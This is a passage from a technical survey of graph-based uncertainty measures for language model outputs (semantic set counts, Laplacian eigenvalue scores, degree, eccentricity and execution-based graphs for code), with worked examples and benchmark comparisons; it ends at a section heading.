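The improvement looks smaller against the original figures. In the experiments where a GPT model marked the answers, Ao and colleagues list nearly the same accuracies and the same NumSet results as *Generating with Confidence*, which suggests that both papers used the same answers and marks. However, Ao and colleagues report lower AUARCs for Deg on the NLI graph than Lin and colleagues did. On CoQA with LLaMA, they give 79.34 for the NLI graph and 81.28 for their own graph, while Lin and colleagues reported 81.50 for the NLI graph. Over the six combinations of model and dataset, the average gain for Deg is 1.2 points over Ao and colleagues'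 NLI baseline and 0.1 points over the originally published one. For Ecc, the average gain over the original baseline is about 0.8 points.

The compression step may also account for much of the effect. On CoQA with gpt-3.5-turbo, Ecc has an AUARC of 83.94 with the NLI graph, 84.23 with the full CLIP features and 87.34 with the compressed ones. Replacing CLIP with any of three ordinary language encoders lowered the AUARC by no more than 0.7 points on TriviaQA. Ao and colleagues report that their method takes about twice as long as the NLI graph. Text features, particularly compressed ones, are therefore worth trying, but these results don't give reason to expect a consistent gain.

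### Keeping the direction of entailment

Averaging the scores from the two orders, 0.87 and 0.26, gave 0.56, which hides that one answer was a more specific version of the other. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two numbers separate. Its graph has an edge in each direction between every pair of answers. The weight of the edge from i to j is the probability that answer i entails answer j plus the Jaccard similarity of the two answers.

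The normalised Laplacian assumes a symmetric table, so they replace it with the random-walk Laplacian,

L_rw = I − D_out^(−1) A,

where A is the table of directed weights and D_out holds its row sums. The name comes from a walker who moves between answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the outgoing weights. In the Canberra example, leaving out the word overlap and keeping 1s on the diagonal, the walker moves from the longer answer to the shorter one with probability 0.87/1.87 = 0.46 and back with probability 0.26/1.26 = 0.21.

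Da and colleagues then apply the EigV formula to the eigenvalues of this matrix. The two Canberra answers score 1.33, compared with 1.28 for the averaged graph, so keeping the direction slightly raises the uncertainty score for this pair. With three or more answers, an asymmetric table can give complex eigenvalues. The formula's max(0, 1 − λ) isn't defined for complex numbers, so an implementation needs a rule for handling them, such as using only the real part.

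They made two further changes. Llama-3 rewrote vague answers as full claims before the comparison, turning "These three" into "Three students became heroes", for example. They also averaged the directed score with an existing score, after putting both on a common scale using their mean and standard deviation over a set of questions. These are some of the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 on CoQA:

| Existing score | Alone | Combined with the directed score |
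|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 0.510 | 0.666 |
| Ecc, contradiction | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| Deg, entailment | 0.676 | 0.680 |
| EigV, entailment | 0.677 | 0.681 |

The large gains occur where the existing score was weak, and averaging a weak score with almost any better one would improve it. For Deg and EigV with entailment, the gain is about 0.4 points. Even that gain can't be credited to direction, because the combined score also benefits from the rewriting and the word overlap. Da and colleagues tested the method without the rewriting, but that test doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of word overlap.

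### Separating implication from conflict

Semantic entropy treats "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as separate meanings, although a model that gives both hasn't contradicted itself. Dong and colleagues' method, Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), uses the direction of entailment to represent how such answers are related. It first groups answers that entail each other. It then draws an implication edge from one group to another when entailment holds only in that direction, so edges run from specific answers to general ones.

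Groups that no other group implies are called roots, and they contain the most specific answers. Each root collects its own share of the samples plus the shares of all groups it implies. After rescaling these totals to add up to 1, the method computes their entropy. It also draws incompatibility edges between roots that contradict each other, and calculates their density d, the share of possible edges that are present. The score is

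LGU = (1 + d) × entropy over the roots.

Suppose a model dates a building to "1926" twice, "the 1920s" twice and "1935" once. Discrete semantic entropy uses the shares 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and is 1.05. Because "1926" implies "the 1920s", LGU adds their shares to get 0.8. The share for "1935" is still 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. The two roots, "1926" and "1935", contradict each other, so d is 1 and LGU is 1.00. If the fifth answer had also been "1926", discrete semantic entropy would still be 0.67, but LGU would be 0 because there would be only one root.

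This treatment of general answers can understate the uncertainty of a specific one. Four answers of "the 1920s" and one of "1926" also give an LGU of 0, because LGU groups all the general answers with the single specific one. That score is reasonable for the decade but far too low for the year, so it shouldn't be used to decide whether to publish "1926".

In cases A and B, no city implies another and all the cities exclude each other, so LGU is exactly twice the semantic entropy and ranks the two questions in the same order. The method can only change the ranking much when answers differ in how specific they are. Dong and colleagues counted how often this happens. On average, 64% of questions in TriviaQA and 93% in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, had at least one implication edge. The share ranged from 39% for Llama-2-13b-chat on TriviaQA to 99% for Falcon-7b on SQuAD.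 LGU's advantage over semantic entropy was negligible where the share was below half.

The experiments covered eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four datasets and three measures of quality. LGU had the best value in about half of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the best average rank. On Natural Questions with Falcon-7b-instruct, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.681 for semantic entropy and 0.732 for kernel language entropy, a variant that uses graded similarities. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.05, so LGU's lead over kernel language entropy could be noise. The main comparison doesn't include EigV, Deg or Ecc, so it doesn't show whether implication edges improve on the plain average of two entailment probabilities.

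### Running the answers when they are programs

Text comparisons are particularly unreliable for code. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions that find the largest and the smallest item in a list. Their code is almost identical, but one uses > where the other uses <. Word overlap is close to perfect, and CodeBERT, a model that turns code into lists of numbers, places the two functions in the same tight cluster.

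Programs can be run, however, so Ren and colleagues compare their behavior. They run every sampled program on the same inputs and weight each edge by the share of inputs on which the two programs return the same value or stop with the same type of error. Two programs that both run out of time don't count as agreeing, since one may be stuck in an endless loop while the other is just slow. A program with a syntax error has similarity 0 to all others and 1 to itself.

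The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct output, only a set of inputs. About half of these are boundary cases, such as zero, −1, an empty list or a list with one item, and a language model writes the rest as typical examples. The mix matters, as the functions for the largest and smallest item show:

| Input | Largest | Smallest | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 1 | no |
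| [7, 4] | 7 | 4 | no |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | −1 | no |
| [5] | 5 | 5 | yes |
| [] | error | error | yes |

If both functions raise the same type of error for the empty list, their similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. With only the last two inputs, it would be 1, even though the functions do opposite things. The choice of inputs therefore limits how informative an execution-based edge can be. The edge also doesn't reflect differences that leave the output unchanged, such as readability and, within the time limit, speed.

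Ren and colleagues tested this graph on completing, writing, repairing and translating code, with eight models that included gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They summarised it with the entropy of the eigenvalues of W/m rather than with one of the four scores. The best results they report, which are not averages, are correlations between uncertainty and correctness as strong as −0.98, and AUROCs above 0.85 on several benchmarks for separating problems that at least one sample solved from those that none did. Getting these results took far more computation than a typical text graph, because each problem had 100 programs run on up to 20 inputs each, or as many as 2,000 executions. Each execution could take up to five seconds and needed a restricted environment, because model-written programs may be harmful when run.

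## Counting meanings: semantic sets and Laplacian eigenvalues

NumSet and EigV both summarise a similarity matrix by counting the meanings among the answers, NumSet in whole numbers and EigV on a continuous scale.

### Forming the semantic sets

*Generating with Confidence* computes NumSet by running the NLI model on each pair of answers in both orders. Two answers go into the same set if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both orders. NumSet is the final number of sets.

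This rule ignores the neutral probability. The original version by Kuhn and colleagues is stricter and requires entailment to be the most probable of the three labels in both orders. For example, "Canberra" followed by "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" might get probabilities of 0.26 for entailment, 0.71 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction (invented numbers). The first rule merges the two answers, because 0.26 is more than 0.04 and the other order is clearly entailment. The stricter rule keeps them apart because neutral is the most probable label. NumSet is therefore 1 under the first rule and 2 under the stricter one.

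Both rules assume that sameness of meaning is transitive. In the Olympia example, where the long answer matches both short ones but they don't match each other, the count depends on how the program forms the sets:

| Grouping rule | Order of the answers | NumSet |
|---|---|---|
| Join any two sets that contain a matching pair | any | 1 |
| Compare each new answer with the first member of each set | "Olympia, Greece", "Olympia", "Greece" | 1 |
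| Compare each new answer with the first member of each set | "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece", "Greece" | 2 |
| Require every pair within a set to match | any | 2 |

Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only the first member of each set, so five answers with the same meaning need four comparisons instead of ten. They acknowledge that the sets can depend on the order of the answers, but report that the groupings they inspected usually looked clear-cut.

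Classifier errors are probably a bigger problem. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples per dataset by hand and found that the classifier was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, however, only 61 of the 100 verdicts they checked were right, because many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source paragraph. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers can therefore make the count unreliable.

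*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check with a newer version of the classifier. A person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions with several correct answers by meaning. On questions where the person found only one meaning, the classifier agreed on 89% of the pairs and wrongly separated the rest, an error that inflates NumSet.

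### Why zero eigenvalues count groups

EigV starts from the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

The diagonal entry of L for answer i is 1 − 1/d_i, and the entry for two different answers i and j is −w_ij/√(d_i d_j). An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per answer and not all zero, that multiplication by L only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. Since L is symmetric, it has m real eigenvalues, counting repeats.

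A connected component is a set of answers that edges link to each other, directly or through other answers, but not to anything outside the set. The eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly as many times as the graph has connected components. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* proves this from a formula that holds for any list of numbers f:

fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i/√d_i − f_j/√d_j)²

The sum runs over all i and j. To check the formula, expand the square. The squared terms add up to Σ f_i², because row i of W sums to d_i, and the cross terms give −fᵀD^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2)f. The proof then has four steps:

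1. No weight is negative, so the right-hand side can't be negative. For an eigenvector f, the left-hand side is λ Σ f_i², so λ can't be negative either.
2. If λ is 0, every term of the sum must be 0. Whenever an edge joins i and j, f_i/√d_i therefore equals f_j/√d_j.
3. Following the edges, f_i/√d_i must have the same value throughout a component.
4. Conversely, choose any value c for each component and set f_i = c√d_i. Row i of Lf is then c√d_i − (c/√d_i) Σ_j w_ij = c√d_i − c√d_i = 0.

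With k components there are k independent choices of c, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs k times.

The formula also explains eigenvalues slightly above 0. If the squared entries of f add up to 1, λ equals the sum on the right, which is small only when f_i/√d_i changes mainly across weak edges. A small eigenvalue therefore indicates that the answers can be divided into groups that are almost separate.

### From whole numbers to a continuous count

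Lin and colleagues define EigV as

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k),

where the sum runs over all m eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0 adds a full meaning to the count, an eigenvalue of 0.3 adds 0.7, and an eigenvalue of 1 or more adds nothing.

When similarity is hard and the answers form separate groups, EigV equals NumSet. In a group of n answers, every degree is n, so every entry in the group's block of D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2) is 1/n. That block has one eigenvalue of 1 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 0, so the group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 1 to L. Cases A and B both have three groups, so the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and EigV is 3.

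With soft similarities the graph is usually a single component, as Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, so 0 occurs only once. The sizes of the other eigenvalues still reflect the groups. These are the values for case A:

| Pattern in the eigenvector | λ | Added to EigV |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra against the other two cities | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Sydney against Melbourne | 0.357 | 0.643 |
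| Differences among the Canberra answers (two eigenvectors) | 0.929 each | 0.071 each |
| Total | | 2.50 |

And these are the values for case B:

| Pattern in the eigenvector | λ | Added to EigV |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra against Sydney | 0.238 | 0.762 |
| Melbourne against the other two cities | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Canberra 1 against Canberra 2 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Sydney 1 against Sydney 2 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
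| Total | | 2.62 |

Any row is easy to check by hand. For Sydney against Melbourne in case A, the vector has 1 for Sydney, −1 for Melbourne and 0 for the three Canberra answers. Multiplying L by this vector gives (1 − 1/1.4) + 0.1/1.4 = 0.357 for Sydney, −0.357 for Melbourne, and 0 for each Canberra answer because the two terms cancel.

EigV is below 3 in both cases because the similarity of 0.1 between different cities makes them count as slightly less than separate meanings. The imperfect similarity between wordings raises EigV by 0.14 in case A and 0.19 in case B.

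To get a whole number, one can instead look for a gap in the eigenvalues. In spectral clustering, a jump after the kth eigenvalue is a sign of k groups. The largest jump comes after the third eigenvalue in both cases, from 0.357 to 0.929 in case A and from 0.333 to 0.905 in case B, so both have three groups.

Lin and colleagues give two real examples with ten answers each. When asked which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in, the model gave answers with two or three different meanings among them, and EigV was slightly above 2. Its answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier were more diverse, and EigV was almost 6.

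### Eigenvalues above 1

The eigenvalues of L can exceed 1. *Advanced Graph Clustering Methods* (2024) gives an upper limit of 2, which an eigenvalue reaches only if a component is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. In a graph of answers, the eigenvalues stay below 2 because each answer has an edge to itself.

Lin and colleagues leave out eigenvalues above 1 because only the smallest few carry important information about the groups. Without the max in the formula, an eigenvalue of 1.2 would also subtract 0.2 from the count of meanings, which makes little sense.

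The three Olympia answers show where such an eigenvalue comes from. With hard similarity, "Olympia, Greece" has degree 3 and each short answer has degree 2. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.5 and 1.167, so EigV is 1.5, halfway between the two possible values of NumSet. The eigenvector for 1.167 groups the answers poorly, because it separates the long answer from both of its matches and puts together the two short answers, which don't match.

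### A shortcut through the degrees

The examples suggest a simpler way to compute EigV. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. With 1s on the diagonal of W, the diagonal entries of L are 1 − 1/d_i, so

Σ λ_k = m − Σ 1/d_i, and therefore Σ (1 − λ_k) = Σ 1/d_i.

EigV differs from the last sum only in replacing negative terms with 0, which can't lower the total. Hence

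EigV ≥ 1/d_1 + 1/d_2 + … + 1/d_m,

with equality exactly when no eigenvalue of L exceeds 1.

In case A, the right-hand side is 3/2.8 + 2/1.4 = 2.50. In case B, it is 4/2.1 + 1/1.4 = 2.62. Both match the totals from the eigenvalues. For the hard version of the Olympia example, the sum is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.33, and EigV is larger by about 0.17, the amount by which the third eigenvalue exceeds 1.

The reciprocal of an answer's degree is the fraction of a meaning that the answer counts as. In a hard group of three, each answer has degree 3 and counts as a third of a meaning, so the group adds up to 1. In the soft version of case A, each Canberra answer counts as 0.36 of a meaning and each of the other two as 0.71.

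When equality holds, EigV depends only on the degrees, so two graphs with the same degrees have the same EigV even if their edges are arranged differently. A user can compute it without finding the eigenvalues, by summing each row of W and adding the reciprocals of those sums.

Equality holds whenever the similarities are dot products of vectors of length 1. In that case W has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), so no eigenvalue of L exceeds 1. Cosine similarities between text embeddings meet this condition, but they can be used as edge weights only if none is negative.

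A matrix of Jaccard similarities also has no negative eigenvalues. If we put all the words in a random order and label each answer with whichever of its words comes first, two answers get the same label with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Each ordering therefore divides the answers into groups, and the hard similarity matrix for those groups has no negative eigenvalues. The Jaccard matrix is the average of these matrices over all orderings, so it has none either. EigV for a word-overlap graph is therefore always the sum of the reciprocal degrees.

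NLI similarities have no such guarantee, because the classifier scores each pair separately and its scores can conflict. A conflict doesn't always change the result. For example, the soft Olympia similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 produce no eigenvalue above 1, so both calculations give 1.46.

The identity may help explain why EigV and Deg performed so similarly in the tests by Lin and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang, since Deg also uses only the degrees. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) found strong agreement among the graph scores when they applied them to programs that turn a sentence into a diagram of its meaning. They compared several candidate diagrams for each sentence instead of several answers to a question.

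The inequality can also be used to test software. An EigV below the sum of the reciprocal degrees means that the program contains an error or omits the 1s on the diagonal. With zeros on the diagonal, EigV falls to 1.14 in case A and 1.55 in case B. Zeros would also leave L undefined for a hard graph in which an answer matches no other, because that answer would have degree 0.

### Ignoring the size of the groups

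NumSet counts a meaning that occurs once the same as one that occurs 18 times. Twenty answers that split 18/1/1 and twenty that split 7/7/6 both have a count of 3, although in the first case the model nearly always gives the same answer. Semantic entropy, by contrast, weights the groups by their probability.

EigV has the same weakness with hard similarity, but less so with soft similarity. The table keeps the similarity of 0.8 within groups and varies the similarity between groups:

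| Split of 20 answers | NumSet | EigV, 0.1 between groups | EigV, 0 between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18/1/1 | 3 | 1.91 | 3.23 |
| 7/7/6 | 3 | 2.91 | 3.61 |

If edges between groups have weight 0.1, a stray answer's 19 weak edges raise its degree from 1 to 2.9, so it counts as about a third of a meaning. How strongly EigV discounts stray answers therefore depends on the probability the classifier assigns to unrelated pairs, which the user doesn't choose.

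The continuous count still works much better in practice. These are AUARCs, in percent, from the question-level tests by Lin and colleagues, with 20 answers and entailment similarity for EigV:

| Questions and model | Random | NumSet | EigV | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 61.18 | 78.78 | 85.01 | 87.03 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-3.5-turbo | 87.42 | 93.18 | 95.16 | 99.09 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 62.46 | 67.58 | 81.27 | 86.29 |
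| CoQA, gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.76 | 80.69 | 88.80 | 97.45 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 23.63 | 28.18 | 40.42 | 47.67 |

On CoQA with gpt-3.5-turbo, NumSet covers 5% of the distance from random to perfect ranking, while EigV covers 51%. On TriviaQA with the same model, the shares are 49% and 66%. Ties probably explain much of the difference. In earlier tests by Kuhn and colleagues, ten sampled answers to a CoQA question had fewer than two meanings on average, even when the model was wrong. NumSet can't rank questions that all have a count of 1, but EigV can rank them by how closely their answers match.

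### The count depends on the number of answers

Another sample can add a new meaning but can't remove one, so NumSet tends to rise with m. If the model gives a meaning with probability p, the chance that the meaning appears at least once in m answers is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The sum of these chances over all meanings is the expected NumSet if the classifier makes no errors.

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time, "Sydney" 10%, and "Melbourne" and "Perth" 5% each:

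| Answers sampled | Expected NumSet |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 3.16 |

The model and the question are the same in every row, so a user who withholds answers when NumSet is 3 or more would withhold the answer to this question much more often with 20 samples than with five. EigV also changes with m, though less. Quadrupling the counts in case A to 12/4/4 raises it from 2.50 to 2.73. A threshold chosen for one sample size shouldn't be reused for another.

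Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily make the count a better predictor of errors. Lin and colleagues found that most of their scores improved as m increased, but NumSet's performance changed little with m across their models and datasets. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, its performance seemed to get worse. They attribute this to NumSet predicting the quality of the first few answers better than the quality of later ones.

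When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of candidates per sentence from three to ten, the prediction–rejection ratio, averaged over the scoring methods, fell for most of the six programs they tested. For one program it fell below 0, which is worse than random ranking. However, their candidates were the programs' highest-ranked outputs rather than random samples, so enlarging the set meant adding outputs to which the program assigned lower probabilities.

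### Meanings that the sample misses

Even a perfect classifier can count only the meanings that appear in the sample. McCabe and colleagues use the term "semantic alphabet size" for the number of meanings the model could give. They use a Zipf distribution to illustrate how a sample can miss some of them. In this distribution, the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With more than four possible meanings, they expect ten answers to miss at least one. With five, the expected NumSet is 4.0.

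Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. One solution, the Good–Turing method, uses the number of species seen only once, because many such species suggest that others remain unseen. For n answers with k observed meanings, of which f₁ occur once, McCabe and colleagues estimate the alphabet size as

kn/(n − f₁).

The fraction 1 − f₁/n estimates how much of the probability belongs to the meanings already seen. Dividing k by this fraction gives the total number of meanings only if all meanings are equally likely. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so the estimate still tends to be too low. It is also undefined when every answer has a different meaning, because the fraction is then 0.

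EigV has a different flaw as an estimate of this number, since it can be lower than the count of meanings already observed, as in cases A and B. McCabe and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which takes the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and EigV, or EigV alone if every answer is different. With the invented similarities, the estimates for five answers are:

| Split | NumSet | Good–Turing | EigV | Hybrid |
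|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/1/1 (case A) | 3 | 5 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 2/2/1 (case B) | 3 | 3.75 | 2.62 | 3.75 |
| 2/1/1/1 | 4 | 10 | 3.10 | 10 |
| 1/1/1/1/1 | 5 | undefined | 3.57 | 3.57 |

The hybrid ranks case A above case B because A has two meanings that occur once and B has only one. It also gives its lowest value to five answers that all differ. Sampling ten answers, as McCabe and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because one matching pair and eight unmatched answers would give an estimate of 45, while ten different answers can't score above 10.

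McCabe and colleagues tested how well eleven scores detect wrong answers, using five models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters and three datasets. They compared the scores' AUROCs two at a time and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which ranks competitors from the results of their matches. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the ranks of the four counts:

| Score | Rank among eleven |
|---|---|
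| EigV | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid | 1 to 4 |
| NumSet | 7 to 11 |
| Good–Turing | 7 to 11 |

Adjusting for unseen meanings brought no clear benefit here. Good–Turing performed in the same range as the plain count, and the hybrid didn't outrank EigV. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so EigV can do well while underestimating the number of meanings. This makes EigV a poor choice for reporting how many different answers a model could give.

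## Scores that also rank each answer: degree and eccentricity

Deg and Ecc, the two scores that can also rank a question's answers, start from the same similarity matrix as NumSet and EigV. Deg uses only the row sums of the matrix, while Ecc uses the eigenvectors of L to represent each answer as a point in space.

### The degree score

*Generating with Confidence* defines the two versions of Deg as

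U(x) = trace(mI − D)/m² and C(x, s_i) = d_i/m.

The trace of mI is m², so U is also 1 − (d_1 + … + d_m)/m². In case A, three answers have degree 2.8 and two have degree 1.4, so the degrees add up to 11.2 and U is 1 − 11.2/25 = 0.552. In case B, the degrees add up to 9.8, and U is 0.608. Unlike NumSet, Deg gives the tie in case B a higher uncertainty than the clear majority in case A. In case A, C is 0.56 for each Canberra answer and 0.28 for the other two.

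Adding up the degrees means adding up every entry of W, so we can rewrite the uncertainty as

U(x) = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j (1 − w_ij).

This is the average dissimilarity of two answers picked at random, where the same answer may come up twice. Case A has 25 ordered pairs. Five contain the same answer twice (dissimilarity 0), six contain two wordings of Canberra (0.2 each), and 14 contain different cities (0.9 each). The total is 13.8, and dividing by 25 gives 0.552 again. Differences in wording account for 0.048 of the score and differences between cities for 0.504.

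With the same similarities, five wordings of "Canberra" would score 0.16 and five different cities would score 0.72, so a user who expects 0 for complete agreement and 1 for complete disagreement would misread the score. Lin and colleagues caution that the raw confidence values are hard to interpret.

Averaging the two orders of each pair makes W symmetric. This doesn't change U, because the total of the matrix stays the same, but it can change C. In the earlier example, "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" entailed "Canberra" with probability 0.87, and "Canberra" entailed the longer answer with probability 0.26. Without averaging, the row sums would give the longer answer a confidence of 0.94 and the shorter one 0.63, whereas averaging gives both 0.78.

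LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores, implements the same formula. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.deg_mat* averages W with its transpose, puts the row sums in D, and returns the trace of m − D divided by m². One comment in the file wrongly equates smaller distances between answers with greater uncertainty, but a later one gives the correct reading, that higher values mean more uncertainty. The function uses the diagonal of the stored NLI matrix as it is, so a user should check that it contains 1s. Zeros there would raise U by 1/m, from 0.552 to 0.752 in case A.

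### Hard groups and Rao's quadratic entropy

With hard similarity, every answer in a group of n has degree n, so the group adds n² to the total of W. If the groups have shares p_1, p_2 and so on of the sample, the uncertainty becomes

U = 1 − Σ p_g².

The score is the chance that two answers, drawn at random with replacement, come from different groups. Case A has shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so its score is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. Case B has shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give 0.64.

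Squaring the shares makes Deg sensitive to group sizes, which NumSet ignores. Twenty answers that split 18/1/1 have a hard Deg of 0.185, and twenty that split 7/7/6 have 0.665.

The formula, an average distance between two independently drawn elements, is much older than language models. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) identifies it as Gini's index of mutability when identical elements are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. In 1982, the statistician C. R. Rao allowed other distances, and the result is called Rao's quadratic entropy. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on measures of diversity, uses one minus a similarity as the distance, as Deg does. The question-level Deg is therefore Rao's quadratic entropy with a weight of 1/m on each sampled answer.

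Researchers also use the same quantity to study the diversity of language model outputs. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calculates it for sets of responses, using one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings as the distance. If every embedding has length 1, the score equals 1 − ‖c‖², where c is the average of the embeddings, so a program can compute Deg from the m embeddings without comparing pairs. This shortcut requires similarities that are dot products, so it doesn't apply to entailment probabilities.

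Deg also has a simple relation to EigV. EigV is at least the sum of the reciprocal degrees, and the sum of m reciprocals is never less than m² divided by the sum of the original numbers. The degrees add up to m²(1 − U), so

EigV ≥ 1/(1 − U).

For case A, the right-hand side is 2.23 and EigV is 2.50. For case B, they are 2.55 and 2.62. The gap is small when the degrees are similar. EigV gives more weight to poorly connected answers, because the reciprocal of a small degree is large.

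### Correcting for the number of answers

If no two answers have anything in common, only the diagonal of W contributes to the degrees, and U reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/m, which is 0.8 for five answers and 0.95 for twenty. A score of 0.8 therefore means total disagreement among five answers but some agreement among twenty.

The same effect shifts the whole scale. Let Q be the expected dissimilarity of two fresh answers from the model. A share 1/m of the ordered pairs in the sample pair an answer with itself and contribute nothing, so the expected value of U is (1 − 1/m)Q. For the model that answers "Canberra" 80% of the time, "Sydney" 10%, and "Melbourne" and "Perth" 5% each, Q is 0.345 with hard similarity:

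| Answers sampled | Maximum U | Expected U | Chance that all answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.276 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.311 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.328 | 1% |

Multiplying U by m/(m − 1) removes the self-pairs and brings the expected value to 0.345 in every row. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) gives the average pairwise distance in this form, with n(n − 1) in the denominator. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* applies the same correction, a factor of 50/49 for its 50 responses per model. With the correction, case A scores 0.69 and case B scores 0.76.

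The correction never changes the ranking of questions that all have the same number of answers, so it has no effect on AUROC or AUARC there. It helps when m varies, for instance because a program discards empty or unfinished answers. But it can't make up for a small sample. Five answers from this model would all be "Canberra" a third of the time (last column), and the corrected score would then still be 0.

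### Deg as the expected loss from answering

Deg also measures how much a user can expect to lose by publishing an answer. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) assume that an answer's usefulness is its similarity to the correct answer. The correct answer is unknown, so they use the model's own distribution of answers in its place. The loss from publishing an answer is then its expected dissimilarity to another answer from the model.

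Publishing one sampled answer at random has an expected loss equal to the average dissimilarity, which the question-level Deg estimates. Publishing the answer with the highest expected similarity has a lower expected loss. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a standard way to choose among candidate texts, and picking the answer with the highest Deg confidence estimates this choice from the samples.

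Wang and Holmes conclude that each policy needs its own measure of uncertainty. For a user who publishes the best-connected answer, the matching score is one minus the highest confidence:

| | Random answer: U | Best-connected answer: 1 − highest C |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.552 | 0.44 |
| Case B | 0.608 | 0.58 |

The two cases differ more in the second column. Choosing the best-connected answer is much safer than choosing at random when there is a clear majority, but it helps little when there is a tie.

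All four values are too low as estimates of the loss because each answer is also compared with itself, which is always a perfect match. Comparing each answer only with the other four raises the values in the second column to 0.55 and 0.725. Another solution is to draw the candidates separately from the answers used to judge them, which Wang and Holmes's setup allows.

This interpretation lets a user test whether the raw values match actual losses. The user could collect the questions with a predicted loss near 0.55 and measure the average dissimilarity between the published answers and the reference answers. If it is 0.75, the model is overconfident on those questions. Repeating this across the range of scores gives a reliability diagram without marking each answer as right or wrong.

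The test depends on a similarity measure that reflects what the user values. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of its answer but adds different supporting facts each time. Few of the full texts entail each other, so measuring similarity by entailment gives high uncertainty, although the user may care only about the answer the texts share. Wang and Holmes add that a score derived from this theory won't always outperform other scores, particularly if the model is badly miscalibrated.

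### Computing eccentricity

Eccentricity follows from the earlier observation that eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary mainly between groups of answers. The calculation has six steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L, with every eigenvector scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others.
2. Keep the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie below a cutoff.
3. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns. Row i then holds the k coordinates of answer i.
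4. Subtract the mean of each column, which moves the centre of the points to the origin.
5. Take the length of each row as the answer's distance from the centre. The confidence C is minus this distance.
6. Square the distances, add them up and take the square root. The result is U.

Lin and colleagues considered cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.9, and LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.eccentricity module* lists 0.9 as the default. Case A has eigenvalues of 0, 0.286, 0.357, 0.929 and 0.929, so a cutoff of 0.9 keeps the first three eigenvectors:

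| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.286 | λ = 0.357 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Canberra answer | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.354 | −0.612 | 0.707 |
| Melbourne | 0.354 | −0.612 | −0.707 |
| Mean of the five answers | 0.441 | −0.072 | 0 |

Subtracting the means gives these coordinates and distances:

| Answer | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Canberra answer | 0.059 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.365 |
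| Sydney | −0.088 | −0.541 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| Melbourne | −0.088 | −0.541 | −0.707 | 0.894 |

The three Canberra answers share one point because the two eigenvectors that distinguish them have eigenvalues above the cutoff. The squared distances are 0.133 for each Canberra answer and 0.8 for each of the other two. They add up to 2, so U is √2, or about 1.41.

In case B, the same cutoff keeps three eigenvectors. The four Canberra and Sydney answers are each 0.548 from the centre, and Melbourne is 0.894 from it. The squared distances are 0.3 four times and 0.8 once, which again add to 2. The question-level Ecc is therefore √2 in both cases and can't distinguish a majority from a tie.

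### Why the question-level score moves in steps

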